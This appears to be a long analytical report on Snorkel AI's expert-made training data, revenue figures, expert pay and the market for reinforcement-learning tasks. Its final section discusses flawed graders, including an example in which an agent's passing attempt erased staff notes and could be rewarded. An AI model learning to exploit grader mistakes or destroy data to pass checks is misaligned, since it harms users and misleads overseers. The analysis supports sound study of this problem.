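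The basic idea of labeling functions has survived. The test program for the payments task can score a million attempts, just as a labeling function can label a million emails. But a labeling function could be wrong fairly often and still be useful, because other functions could outvote it. A test program usually determines the score alone, so any attempt affected by a mistake in it gets the wrong score. This may be one reason so much of the work is review.

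It is less clear whether Snorkel still estimates accuracy from agreement. The method would suit a process in which many AI models check the same task, since each model could be treated as a labeling function with unknown accuracy. But the models would probably share errors because they learn from similar text, and the basic calculation fails when errors aren't independent. Snorkel has not said whether it combines the models' judgments this way. When two reviewers disagree, Snorkel is known to look for a fault in the criteria, whereas the original method would give the less accurate reviewer less weight.

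The last step of the original method, training a classifier on the combined labels, has no obvious place in the data service, because customers train their own models. Snorkel Evaluate is closer to the old business, because companies use it to build graders for particular jobs. Ratner reported in the May 2025 post that Rox, a startup that makes AI agents for sales teams, built graders with over 99% accuracy, compared with 75% for a basic language-model grader. For a large telecommunications company, the average rose from 55% to 88%. He did not say how many examples these percentages are based on or how much of the gain came from weak supervision.

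Microsoft's *How Snorkel AI helps enterprises build AI agents they can trust* (2026) describes a similar project for a business customer. The team rewrote the evaluation criteria to match experts' judgment and made the training data more like real use. Experts then accepted 95% of the system's output. This is a business partner's account, since the system runs on Microsoft's cloud service. It attributes the result to better criteria and data, and both depend more on expert knowledge than on any statistical method.

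Ratner said in the podcast that Snorkel's current work is "quite a bit different" from what it did at the start, and that what the two have in common is data. The public evidence suggests that weak supervision is now at most one of several tools in Snorkel's production process.

### Who the experts are

Snorkel claims to have tens of thousands of experts, but it hasn't published how many are active in a typical month or how many hours they work. *Power the future of specialized AI*, another of its recruitment pages, lists science, mathematics, coding, insurance, law, finance, medicine and consumer topics, and mentions hundreds of other fields.

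Experts apply online, and Snorkel checks their identity and credentials, which usually takes a few days. They can then choose which projects to apply for. They need no experience with AI. Mathematicians need a master's degree, a doctorate or similar expertise, according to the mathematics version of Snorkel AI's *Join our expert community*. For programmers, professional experience matters more than a degree. A 2025 posting for doctors, Outscal's *Expert Contributor*, required a medical degree and at least the second year of residency, the hospital training that follows medical school in the United States.

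The experts are independent contractors and choose their own hours. Some postings listed a commitment of about five hours a week. On its current pages for programmers, mathematicians and lawyers, Snorkel accepts only contractors based in the United States and excludes residents of California, where it has its headquarters. It gives no reason, but it may exclude Californians because state law generally treats workers as employees unless the company can show otherwise. In May 2025 Snorkel described its network as global, so it may recruit in other countries through other channels, but the pages for experts don't list any.

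Snorkel pays by the task, and experts see the amount before they start. The recruitment pages don't show any rates, but some older job postings did:

- Snorkel AI's *Expert Contributor*, a general posting that was online in April 2025, offered $80 for each accepted question, at least $20 for each question submitted and $10 for each review of another expert's work.
- Snorkel AI's *Expert Contributor* (2025), a posting for lawyers from March of that year, offered $10 to $100 per task. Rates depended on the quality and complexity of the work and on the expert's education and background.
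- Built In's *Data Annotator*, an undated posting for people to write and review reasoning tasks, offered $10 to $50 per high-quality submission.
- The posting for doctors promised that they could "easily" make at least $80 an hour.

These amounts are hard to convert into hourly pay, because that depends on how long a task takes and how often Snorkel accepts the result. At the April 2025 rates, a question that takes two hours to write would pay $40 an hour if accepted and $10 if rejected, so an expert with half of their questions accepted would average $25 an hour. Snorkel now tells mathematicians that the average handling time is between 60 and 390 minutes. At 390 minutes, the $80 for an accepted question would come to about $12 an hour, although Snorkel may well pay more for such long tasks.

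張 and 中财网 report that Snorkel can pay experts better because it sells data products instead of hours of work, and that it still keeps healthy margins. This is plausible, because if automation lets an expert finish more tasks in a day, Snorkel can raise the expert's pay without raising its cost per task. But the company has not published average pay, acceptance rates or the share of its revenue that goes to experts. Most of the postings that list rates are from early 2025, before most of the growth, so current pay could be quite different. It is also unclear whether experts are paid for time spent studying a project's guidelines. Snorkel encourages them to study the guidelines "to maximize your earnings", but its recruitment page mentions payment only for approved questions and completed reviews, plus occasional bonuses.

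## What does the $375 million revenue figure measure?

The $375 million figure comes from one sentence in Ratner's blog post, which Deutscher quotes. Ratner wrote that Snorkel "this week crossed an annualized revenue run rate of $375 million" and that "we've grown over 18 times" since the data service launched "nearly a year ago". *Snorkel AI Raised $350 Million at a $3.5 Billion Valuation* (2026), a short article on the investment news site HedgeCo.Net, points out that Snorkel left revenue out of its press release for the funding round.

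### What grew 18-fold

"We" could mean the data service or the whole company. 張 takes it to mean the data service. 張 and 中财网 also report that the whole company has a run rate of more than $350 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier. Both figures apparently come from Reuters.

Those figures fit the whole company better. Going from $20 million to $375 million is 18.75-fold growth, which matches "over 18 times". If Ratner meant only the data service, and it made up $5 million of the $20 million a year ago, 18-fold growth would bring it to $90 million a year. Software revenue would then have to grow 19-fold, from $15 million to $285 million, at a company that had just laid off many of its software engineers. The data service much more likely grew faster than the company did. If software revenue stayed at $15 million, for example, the data service grew 72-fold, from $5 million to $360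 million.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone may have derived the $20 million figure by dividing $375 million by 18, which gives $20.8 million. There is little other evidence about Snorkel's earlier revenue. In November 2025, Snorkel AI (2025) announced that it ranked 487th on the accounting firm Deloitte's list of the 500 fastest-growing North American technology companies. Companies need at least $5 million in current-year revenue to qualify, and the ranking compares 2021 with 2024, so Snorkel probably earned at least that much in 2024. Revenue trackers publish estimates that are incompatible with Reuters' figures. For example, GetLatka's *Snorkel AI revenue, valuation & funding* gives $148 million for October 2025 without citing a source.

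Reuters's figure of "more than $350 million" may be slightly older than the $375 million figure. At the past year's average pace, Snorkel's run rate would rise from $350 million to $375 million in about nine days.

### How a run rate works

A company calculates its run rate like this:

run rate = revenue in a short recent period × number of such periods in a year

A run rate of $375 million could therefore mean revenue of about $31 million in one month or $94 million in one quarter. Snorkel has not said which period it used. Ratner wrote that the company passed the mark in a week of September that was not the end of a month or a quarter. This suggests that Snorkel tracks a rolling total, perhaps for the last four weeks or thirty days. It could also have counted contracts it had signed but not yet fulfilled, as some startups do.

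Run rates are useful for fast-growing companies because last year's revenue describes a much smaller business. But readers easily mistake them for revenue already earned. GetLatka, for instance, lists the $375 million as Snorkel's "annual revenue".

Snorkel has almost certainly earned much less than that in the past year. Suppose its run rate grew smoothly by a factor of 18 over twelve months. The monthly growth factor is the twelfth root of 18, or about 1.27, so the run rate rose by about 27% a month. It roughly doubled every quarter:

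| | Run rate at the end | Revenue during the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $21 million | – |
| First quarter | $43 million | $8 million |
| Second quarter | $88 million | $16 million |
| Third quarter | $182 million | $32 million |
| Fourth quarter | $375 million | $67 million |

The four quarters add up to about $123 million, a third of the run rate, and more than half of that came in the last three months. There is also a direct formula. For anything that grows at a constant percentage rate, the average over the year is:

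average = (end − start) ÷ ln(end ÷ start)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The result is (375 − 20.8) ÷ ln 18 = 354.2 ÷ 2.89, or about $123 million.

This calculation treats $375 million as the annual rate on the last day. If Snorkel instead annualized a full month's revenue, revenue for that month was $31 million, and the same growth implies about $138 million for the year. If it annualized a full quarter's revenue, the total for the year is about $172 million. All three estimates are less than half of $375 million.

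Revenue over the last twelve months also depends on when the growth started, which is uncertain. If the 18-fold growth took the sixteen months since Snorkel AI announced the data service in May 2025, the run rate rose by about 20% a month and revenue over the last twelve months was about $153 million. But the run rate a year earlier would then have been about $43 million, which conflicts with the reported $20 million.

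Growth was probably not smooth, and its timing could change the year's revenue considerably. In an extreme case, if Snorkel stayed at an annual run rate of $20 million for eleven months and then earned $31 million in the twelfth, its revenue for the year would be only about $50 million, with the same run rate at the end. If most of the growth came early, revenue for the year could be well above $172 million.

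### How one delivery can distort it

For a software company, a run rate is often a fair guide to the coming year. A customer who pays $1.2 million for a one-year subscription adds $100,000 to revenue each month of that year. Snorkel's older business worked more like this. But a company that sells a finished dataset can normally count the whole price as revenue when it delivers the data, and the customer may not order another.

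A hypothetical data supplier that earns $20 million in a normal month has a run rate of $240 million. If it also delivers one large dataset for $11.25 million in September, its revenue for the month is $31.25 million and its run rate rises to $375 million. The order adds $135 million to the run rate but only $11.25 million to the company's revenue for the year. If no similar order follows in October, the run rate drops back to $240 million, even though the company has lost no regular business.

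A longer period reduces the distortion. If the same supplier calculated its run rate from the whole quarter's revenue of $71.25 million, the result would be $285 million. The large order would still count four times, down from twelve.

Snorkel has perhaps a few dozen large customers, so individual orders could easily move its run rate by tens of millions of dollars, although nothing suggests that a single order produced the $375 million figure. Companies also choose when to announce a run rate, and naturally prefer to do so when it is high. Monthly figures for the past year would show how much the run rate fluctuates, but Snorkel has not published them.

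### Gross and net revenue

Data suppliers also differ in how much of a customer's payment they count as revenue. Suppose a customer pays $100 and $60 of it goes to the experts who did the work. The supplier's gross revenue is $100, and its net revenue, as data suppliers use the term, is $40.

Whether a company's accounts show the full amount customers pay or only the company's share depends mainly on what it sells. A marketplace that introduces experts to customers and takes a share of each payment may be acting only as a go-between. Under American accounting rules, a go-between counts only its own share as revenue. A company that controls the product before handing it over counts the full price as revenue and lists what it paid to have the product made as a cost. In interviews and blog posts, companies can quote either figure, whichever one their accounts show.

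Because Snorkel sells data products instead of hours of work, expert pay is one of its production costs, like the computing power for its automated checks, and the $375 million most likely includes it. The same $100 sale would look like this:

| | Snorkel | Marketplace quoting gross | Marketplace quoting net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Revenue quoted | $100 | $100 | $40 |
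| Paid to experts | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Left for other costs and profit | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Comparing Snorkel's figure with a marketplace's net revenue would make Snorkel look two and a half times as large as an identical business. Gross revenue is a better comparison but can still mislead, because Snorkel and a marketplace do different amounts of work for the money. A marketplace may pass most of each payment to the experts and leave its customers to design the tasks and check the results. Snorkel also designs the tasks and checks the results, so it probably charges more for each hour of expert time and spends more on engineers and computing.

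A better comparison would use gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct costs of making the product. If Snorkel pays experts 60% of its revenue and has no other direct costs, a run rate of $375 million yields a gross profit of $150 million a year. If it pays them 30%, gross profit is about $263 million.

### What investors paid for each dollar of revenue

The $3.5 billion valuation in Snorkel AI's press release is about 9.3 times the $375 million run rate. Investors often use such revenue multiples for young companies, whose profits are too small or irregular to compare. If the valuation is post-money, meaning it includes the $350 million raised, the existing business is valued at $3.15 billion, or 8.4 times the run rate. The $3.5 billion valuation is about 28 times the estimated $123 million of revenue over the preceding year. Anyone relying on the 9.3 multiple is therefore assuming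 that Snorkel can keep up the sales of its best recent weeks.

It also assumes that those sales will eventually be profitable. If Snorkel's revenue stayed at $375 million with a 20% profit margin, the company would earn $75 million a year and take about 47 years to earn its $3.5 billion valuation. With a 10% margin, it would take about 93 years. Few investors would accept either, so they must expect revenue to grow a lot more. At $1.5 billion of revenue and a 20% margin, profit would be $300 million a year, and the valuation would be less than twelve times that.

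Revenue and revenue multiples are hard to compare between companies that keep different shares of their revenue after direct costs. A software company might keep 80 cents of each dollar, while a data supplier that pays out 60% to experts keeps at most 40 cents. At 9.3 times revenue, investors would pay about $12 for each dollar of the software company's gross profit and at least $23 for each dollar of the data supplier's.

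Snorkel's own multiple has fallen sharply. Investors valued it at $1.3 billion in May 2025. If its run rate was then about $20 million, as it reportedly was that September, they paid 65 times revenue. Since then the run rate has grown about 18-fold, but the valuation has grown only about 2.7-fold. The 2025 price made sense only if revenue was going to grow enormously. A lower multiple is normal after such growth, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that investors have lost confidence. The new investors may also expect lower margins from data than earlier investors expected from software, or doubt that data orders will last as long as subscriptions. The multiple alone isn't enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

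### The profit forecast

Snorkel expects to make a profit in 2026, even while it hires and expands. That profit would be a better sign than the run rate, since a company can increase its revenue quickly by selling data for less than it costs to make. But neither 張 nor 中财网 explains what Snorkel means by profit.

It could mean a full-year profit, or only that the company will be making money by December. If revenue followed the smooth path above until the day of the announcement and then stayed flat, Snorkel would take in roughly $216 million in calendar 2026. A full-year profit would require total costs below that. Reaching a profit by December would be much easier, because monthly revenue is now several times what it was in January.

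Companies also differ in which costs they count when they report a profit. Many startups pay employees partly in shares and leave out this expense. Suppose a company has $200 million of revenue and $190 million of cash costs, and gives its staff shares worth $25 million. It can report a $10 million profit by leaving out the shares, but under standard accounting rules it would have a $15 million loss. Fortune (2024) reported that Scale AI's chief executive at the time, Alexandr Wang, expected the company to be profitable by the end of 2024. The company declined to say whether he meant profit under standard accounting rules or profit that left out certain expenses.

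Snorkel could be profitable and still run short of cash, which is an ordinary reason to raise money. If it pays experts soon after they finish a task and customers take two months to pay, it has to cover the experts' pay in the meantime. At $31 million of monthly revenue with 60% going to experts, that would tie up about $37 million, and the amount would grow with sales.

### What Snorkel has not disclosed

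American private companies generally don't have to publish their accounts, and Snorkel hasn't. Audited accounts would show how much revenue it booked in 2025, whether it counts customers' full payments as revenue, and what its margins are after direct costs and after all costs.

The length of Snorkel's contracts matters as much. A $375 million run rate based on two-year agreements is much safer than one based on orders that customers can stop placing next month. Snorkel has not published the length of its contracts or the value of signed orders it has yet to deliver.

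Snorkel also hasn't broken down its revenue by customer. If ten customers each account for a tenth of revenue, losing one would reduce the run rate to about $338 million. If one customer accounts for half, losing it would reduce the run rate to about $188 million.

Insight Partners and S32 have probably seen most of this, because investors normally examine a company's accounts and main contracts before leading a round of this size. That they invested at a $3.5 billion valuation is some evidence that the revenue is real. But they were investing in Snorkel's future business, and could have accepted a volatile run rate or thin margins at the right price.

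## Why do AI developers buy this data, and does it improve their models?

AI developers buy training data because free sources no longer cover what they need. Language models learned to predict text mostly from the public internet, which holds about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of useful text, according to willdepue in *A Stargate for Data*. The research group Epoch AI projects that high-quality public text could run out between 2026 and 2032, according to 張. That period has begun, but willdepue expects developers to reach the limit "soon", which suggests they haven't reached it yet.

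Snorkel's products are for post-training, so scarce text does not by itself create demand for them. But post-training lets developers improve a model without more text. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 models on the same underlying model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from post-training. Much of that post-training was reinforcement learning, which needs tasks with reliable graders, and the internet has few ready-made ones.

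Programming is the main exception, because public code collections record how people fixed bugs and often include tests for the fixes. According to Kourabi and Patel, the 21,336 coding tasks in SWE-rebench came from 450,000 proposed code changes, of which less than 5% qualified. To qualify, a change had to make some failing tests pass. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from similar public sources. Developers therefore probably don't need to pay for ordinary bug fixes. But a lawyer's memo doesn't come with a test, so somebody has to write the grader. Even in mathematics and coding, willdepue argues, hard tasks are running out.

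Barber and Denain, who consulted 18 people at suppliers and AI developers for Epoch AI's newsletter, found that developers buy environments mainly for reinforcement learning. An employee of one supplier estimated that requests for this use are 10 or 20 times as common as requests for testing models. Developers also save successful attempts and train models to imitate them. One founder said this method appeals especially to developers that are behind, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

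### What developers spend

There are no good statistics on this spending, as the feature article *Feeding the machine* acknowledges before giving a rough figure. Another estimate comes from SemiAnalysis's analysts, who discussed the market in July 2026. 许, in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, reported their discussion in Chinese. The main estimates cover different things:

| Source | Estimate | What it covers | Basis |
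|---|---|---|---|
| 張, citing SemiAnalysis | About $1 billion a year for each leading developer | Human-made training data | Not given |
| Barber and Denain, citing The Information | Over $1 billion in a year | Environments for Anthropic alone | A September 2025 news report of plans under discussion |
| willdepue | About $7 billion a year | Purchases from all suppliers, without in-house work | Not given |
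| *Feeding the machine* | Over $10 billion a year | Developers' data spending, mostly by about five companies | Rough estimates from investors and insiders |
| 许, citing SemiAnalysis | Well over $10 billion in 2026 | Leading developers' combined budgets for environment data | Analysts' statement, no method given |

The figure of $1 billion per developer is the hardest to trace. 張 credits SemiAnalysis but names no publication. The figure fits poorly with the firm's July estimate of $10 billion for five companies, which averages $2 billion each. It may be an older estimate, or a garbled version of The Information's report about one company's possible spending on environments. It is too uncertain to use for more than a rough idea of scale.

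Suppliers' revenue provides a partial check on the totals. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, another SemiAnalysis report (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), gives run rates above $1 billion each for Mercor, Surge and Handshake, which hire experts to make data, and around $100 million each for several younger suppliers. Those three, three of the younger suppliers and Snorkel's $375 million add up to at least $3.7 billion. willdepue mentions a rumor that Mercor alone takes in $2 billion, which would raise the sum to $4.7 billion. Dozens of other companies sell data, so $7 billion is plausible.

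The hours worked on Mercor's platform provide another check on its figure. Kan and colleagues report that experts logged 2,517,000 hours there in the second quarter of 2026, and that average pay recently passed $100 an hour. At $100 an hour, that is about $252 million in pay for the quarter, or roughly $1 billion a year. Customers also pay Mercor's own share, so its gross revenue is probably well above $1 billion a year.

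Gross revenue is the right measure of what developers spend because it includes the experts' pay, which developers ultimately cover. Handshake's gross annualized revenue from AI training is nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million, according to Hornstein and Weinberg in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Older figures can be hard to reconcile. Kourabi and Patel put Scale AI's 2024 revenue at more than $1.4 billion, while Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, quote a Bloomberg report of about $870 million.

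In-house work may explain part of the gap between $7 billion and more than $10 billion. According to Kan and colleagues, Meta announced in May 2026 that about 3,000 of its engineers would make tasks and environments full-time. If each engineer costs Meta $400,000 a year, the group costs $1.2 billion a year, none of which would appear in a supplier's revenue.

Analysts disagree about whether AI developers spend more on data or computing. Barber and Denain say environments cost a fraction of what computing does, and cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Zhu and Kang argue that human-made data probably costs more than the computing used to train a leading model. Both could be right, because a research computing budget covers experiments and failed attempts as well as the final training run.

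### When a task stops teaching

A common method of reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, and the grader gives two of them a score of 1 and the other six a score of 0. The average is 0.25. The training program subtracts this average from each score, so the successful attempts get +0.75 and the failed ones −0.25. These numbers determine how strongly training encourages or discourages each attempt. (The standard version also divides by how widely the scores vary.)

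If all eight attempts succeed, the average is 1 and every attempt gets 0. The same happens if all eight fail, so the model learns nothing either way. When the model has a probability p of passing and makes n independent attempts:

chance of a mixed result = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Model's pass rate | Mixed result with 8 attempts | Mixed result with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
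| 50% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 70% | 94% | Over 99% |
| 90% | 57% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |

Suppose a developer attempts each task eight times and wants 1,000 tasks that produce both passes and failures. It needs to run about 1,010 tasks if the model's pass rate is 50%, but about 13,000 if the pass rate is 99%, so most of the computing is wasted at the higher rate. Making 64 attempts at each task helps, but takes eight times as much computing per task.

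People whom Barber and Denain consulted wanted the model to solve a task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the hardest can become learnable as the model improves. A task the model never solves may also be impossible, unless another expert has solved it without seeing the answer.

The same article says developers might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. At that pass rate, 94% of groups of attempts still include both passes and failures, so developers must have another reason for dropping the task, probably that the model can learn more from harder ones.

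The formula assumes that the grader only passes or fails an attempt. A rubric with ten points can distinguish between eight memos even if none deserves full marks. Tasks with rubrics may therefore stay useful for longer, until most attempts score near the top.

Work habits also change, so an old task might still be difficult but no longer resemble the work customers want done. Kan and colleagues write that a good coding task now involves directing several AI agents at once, a practice that did not exist seven months earlier.

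### Why the costs rise

As a model improves, some of its training tasks become too easy, so developers have a reason to keep buying harder ones, which take more expert time to create. Kan and colleagues report that Mechanize, a supplier of coding tasks, pays its software engineers more than $400,000 a year and expects one good task a week from each, which comes to nearly $8,000 in salary per task.

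Prices appear to have risen, although the figures cover different kinds of tasks. Barber and Denain reported that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 and that $20,000 was rare. Kan and colleagues wrote that by July 2026 leading developers were willing to pay more than $5,000 for a decent coding task, and 许 reports five-figure prices for the best ones. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights raise the price four- or fivefold.

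Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that expensive tasks are worth buying because computing costs so much. In its example, a model attempts a task 64 times, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million, which costs $480. Using the task in five training runs brings the computing cost to $2,400. The developer therefore spends $2,600 in total with a $200 task, or $4,400 with a $2,000 task. The expensive task is the better purchase if the model learns at least 1.7 times as much from it.

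That argument depends heavily on the price of computing, and Mechanize profits from high task prices. If $15 per million tokens is a retail price, the developer's own cost may be far lower. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic keeps at least 85% of what customers pay for direct access to its models, according to 许. At 15% of the assumed price, computing would cost $360 per task. A model would then have to learn about 4.2 times as much from the $2,000 task as from the $200 one to justify the higher price.

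Environments last longer than tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that copies of websites for training cost about $20,000 each, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds and reuses them for later models. At that price, 300 copies would cost $6 million, or 0.06% of a $10 billion market. A copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, so a developer can order new tasks without buying another copy. Coding environments more often contain just one task.

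Developers may also be able to reuse a task many times before replacing it, at least in mathematics, which would reduce demand for new tasks. *Learning from Less* (Bauer, Walshe and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which models trained on the same mathematics problems up to 25 times achieved results close to those of models trained only on new problems.

Making tasks harder can make them less realistic, which Kan and colleagues consider a common fault. They criticize a trip-planning task in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. The instructions supply the details of the trip in more than 1,000 words, but in real life the hard part would be finding those details in emails and on websites. Training on many such tasks could teach a model to follow long instructions without making it better at planning trips.

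### What experiments show

Good evidence supports the general claim that reinforcement learning on well-chosen tasks can improve a model. In an extreme case, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, on a single chosen problem raised its average performance by 17.8%. Four problems worked as well as a set of about 1,200, and sixteen selected problems worked better than sixteen random ones.

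The results varied between models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained less and its training was unstable, although training on one or a few problems still worked as well as training on the full set. For a small model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1, one problem produced a 6.9% gain and four produced 9.4%, but the full set outperformed both by a wider margin.

The large gain from training on a single problem suggests that the model already had most of the necessary skill and learned to use it more reliably. Suppliers could take this result as support for careful selection, but it is also a warning for them, because a developer that needs only a few good problems has little reason to order thousands.

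*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) supports that explanation. The researchers trained several kinds of models on random sets of 8 to 2,048 examples, and the results depended mainly on how much a model had already learned about the subject. When they gave a Llama model more mathematics text before reinforcement learning, it responded to the tasks much as the Qwen models did. A developer may therefore be disappointed if it buys excellent tasks for a subject its model barely knows.

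Bauer and colleagues at Snorkel studied small training sets in *Learning from Less*. They used Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and wrote programs that generated counting, graph and spatial puzzles with known answers. A counting puzzle might ask how many even numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3. Graph puzzles involve networks of connected points, and spatial puzzles involve objects moving on a grid.

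The researchers gave every puzzle to ten different AI models to measure its difficulty. A puzzle was easy if at least 67% of the models solved it and hard if at most 33% did. They then trained Qwen3-4B on 100, 200 or 500 puzzles, either all easy or an even mix of easy, medium and hard. The number of training steps stayed the same for each kind of puzzle, regardless of how many examples there were. The test used 200 new puzzles of mixed difficulty, or 500 for graphs. The table shows the percentage that the model solved:

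| Training set | No training | 100 puzzles | 200 puzzles | 500 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Spatial, easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Spatial, mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

Training improved the score in 16 of 18 cases. The spatial score more than doubled, but the best graph score was only 7.1 points above the untrained model's. Training on 100 easy counting puzzles became unstable and left the model considerably worse at counting.

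Bauer and colleagues conclude that mixed puzzles can be up to five times as efficient as easy ones, because training on 100 mixed puzzles or 500 easy ones gave the same score of 44.2 on the counting task. But 200 easy puzzles already gave 40.0, and with 200 test questions, chance typically shifts each score by about 3.5 points. On the spatial task, 200 easy puzzles did as well as 100 mixed ones, which makes the mixed set twice as efficient. On graphs, the easy set did better at every size. The paper's text also reports higher counting scores for the mixed sets than its table does, up to 50.5%, and doesn't explain the difference.

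Adding puzzles did not reliably help. The counting score fell from 44.2 to 35.5 as the mixed set grew from 100 to 500 puzzles. The number of training steps was fixed, so the model trained less on each puzzle in the larger set, and its validation score was still improving when training stopped. A developer with more computing power might get more out of the larger set by training for longer.

Most attempts at the graph puzzles also failed because the model reached its length limit before giving a usable answer. This happened in 59–65% of attempts with easy puzzles and 67–73% with mixed ones, and harder tasks are of little use if the model doesn't have room to finish them.

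The researchers ran each version only once and did not test whether the puzzles improved the model at anything else. Any gains may transfer poorly to other tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but improve other abilities less than some alternatives do. A developer that wants a better legal assistant may have to buy legal tasks.

None of these experiments tested rubrics written by professionals, which make up much of what Snorkel sells. Snorkel AI's research page includes a summary of a paper on faulty rubrics. According to the summary, earlier studies have shown that rubrics are effective, including in reinforcement learning, but a model's results after training are not enough to diagnose what is wrong with a rubric. If a model improves less than expected, the developer may not know whether to blame the rubric, the tasks or the training method.

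### Does Snorkel's data help, and is it better than its rivals'?

*Learning from Less* provides little evidence about Snorkel's commercial data because programs, rather than experts such as lawyers or doctors, generated its puzzles. The paper supports using cheap automatic tasks, whose answers a program can also compute, more than it supports paying experts.

In a February 2026 project closer to the commercial product, researchers from Snorkel and the University of California, Berkeley trained a 4-billion-parameter model to use financial tools. According to Snorkel AI, it then scored higher than a 235-billion-parameter model on financial tests that Snorkel's experts had prepared. This supports the claim that specialized training can help a small model outperform a much larger general one. But Snorkel helped train the model and made the tests, and the summary doesn't show how much of the gain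 came from expert-made data. To find out, the researchers could train the same model on automatically generated questions and compare the results on a test that Snorkel didn't make.

The market also provides indirect evidence. Kan and colleagues say that Anthropic has bought coding data from environment startups more aggressively than any other leading developer, and that this is one important reason its models are good at coding. That is plausible, but Anthropic's engineers also make coding tasks themselves, and the company may differ from its competitors in staff, computing power and training methods. The example also concerns suppliers in general, not Snorkel specifically.

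Purchases are some evidence that the data is useful. Developers can train one copy of a model with a new dataset and another without it, then compare them before ordering more, so they are unlikely to keep paying large sums for data that never helps. Snorkel's rapid revenue growth is therefore a good sign. Repeat orders for the same kind of data would be stronger evidence, but Snorkel hasn't published how many customers reorder.

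But companies also buy things that turn out to be useless, especially when they fear falling behind. A researcher at an AI developer told Barber and Denain that there were many "useless bad environments" because suppliers hastily built faulty copies of websites. Ratner told Chain of Thought that customers sometimes pay Snorkel only for data that exposes a model's weaknesses. Those payments show that the model failed the tasks, but not that training on them improved it.

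Purchases are even weaker evidence that Snorkel's data is better than its rivals'. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment suppliers, probably in part to push prices down. A developer might choose Snorkel because it delivers sooner, charges less or covers a subject that no other supplier does.

To compare Snorkel's data fairly with a rival's, a developer would train copies of the same model on each, with equal budgets for data and computing. It would then test the models on realistic work that neither supplier had seen, and repeat the training several times to rule out luck. Snorkel has not published such a comparison. AI developers may have made their own, but they have good reason to keep the results private, because competitors could use them to choose which data to buy.

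## What happens when the data or the grader is wrong?

In reinforcement learning, a model learns to do whatever its grader rewards, including things the grader rewards by mistake. In the payments task that illustrated Snorkel's production process, one of the two attempts that passed the tests had erased the staff's notes. If the reviewers had missed this, training on eight attempts with two passes would have given both passing attempts the same +0.75. The model would then have become a little more likely to erase notes in other databases.

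A grader can also reject correct work. If three of eight attempts are correct but the tests wrongly fail one of them, that attempt gets −0.25, the same as the five incorrect ones, so training discourages a correct solution. Rubrics can also give a bad attempt more points than a better one.

Occasional random errors do limited harm. If a grader misjudges a random 10% of attempts, correct attempts still earn an average reward of 0.9 and incorrect ones 0.1, so training still favors correct attempts, but the model learns more slowly. A consistent error is worse because every attempt that exploits it gets rewarded.

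### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 programming tasks based on real faults in open-source software. OpenAI paid programmers to screen the tasks in 2024. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. One test, for the code-checking program Pylint, required a function name that the instructions never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the instructions didn't request.

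OpenAI audited tasks that models tended to fail, so the share of flawed tasks in the whole set is probably lower than 59.4%. But the 82 flawed tasks it found are already 16% of the 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) notes that OpenAI concluded the benchmark had lost its value, partly because of these flaws and partly because models had seen some of the problems in training.

The same fault is especially dangerous for a company that, like Snorkel, looks for tasks models fail. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate tasks have tests that no reasonable solution can pass, and a model always fails 10% of the other 950. The model then always fails 145 tasks, about a third of which are faulty. Running the engineer's own solution may not reveal the problem, because the tests may demand details that only that solution has.

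### Tests that accept incorrect work

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, compared automatic tests with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The researchers scored its work with tests written by the programmers who had originally solved the tasks, and also reviewed it by hand. The agent passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of its work was ready to add to the projects. The study was small and used a model that is now old, but it shows that tests can miss much of what programmers care about, such as documentation and readable code.

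Developers can make tests stricter. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, describes counting a programming attempt as successful only if it fixes the fault and passes separate checks that everything else still works. This catches more bad solutions, but each added test could also reject a good one.

### Partial credit for the wrong things

The rubric for a memo on leaving a lease early, described earlier, had ten points. Two imperfect memos could score as follows:

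| Criterion | Points available | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct notice period | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Right clause of the lease | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Warning about the deposit | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Plain language | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 |

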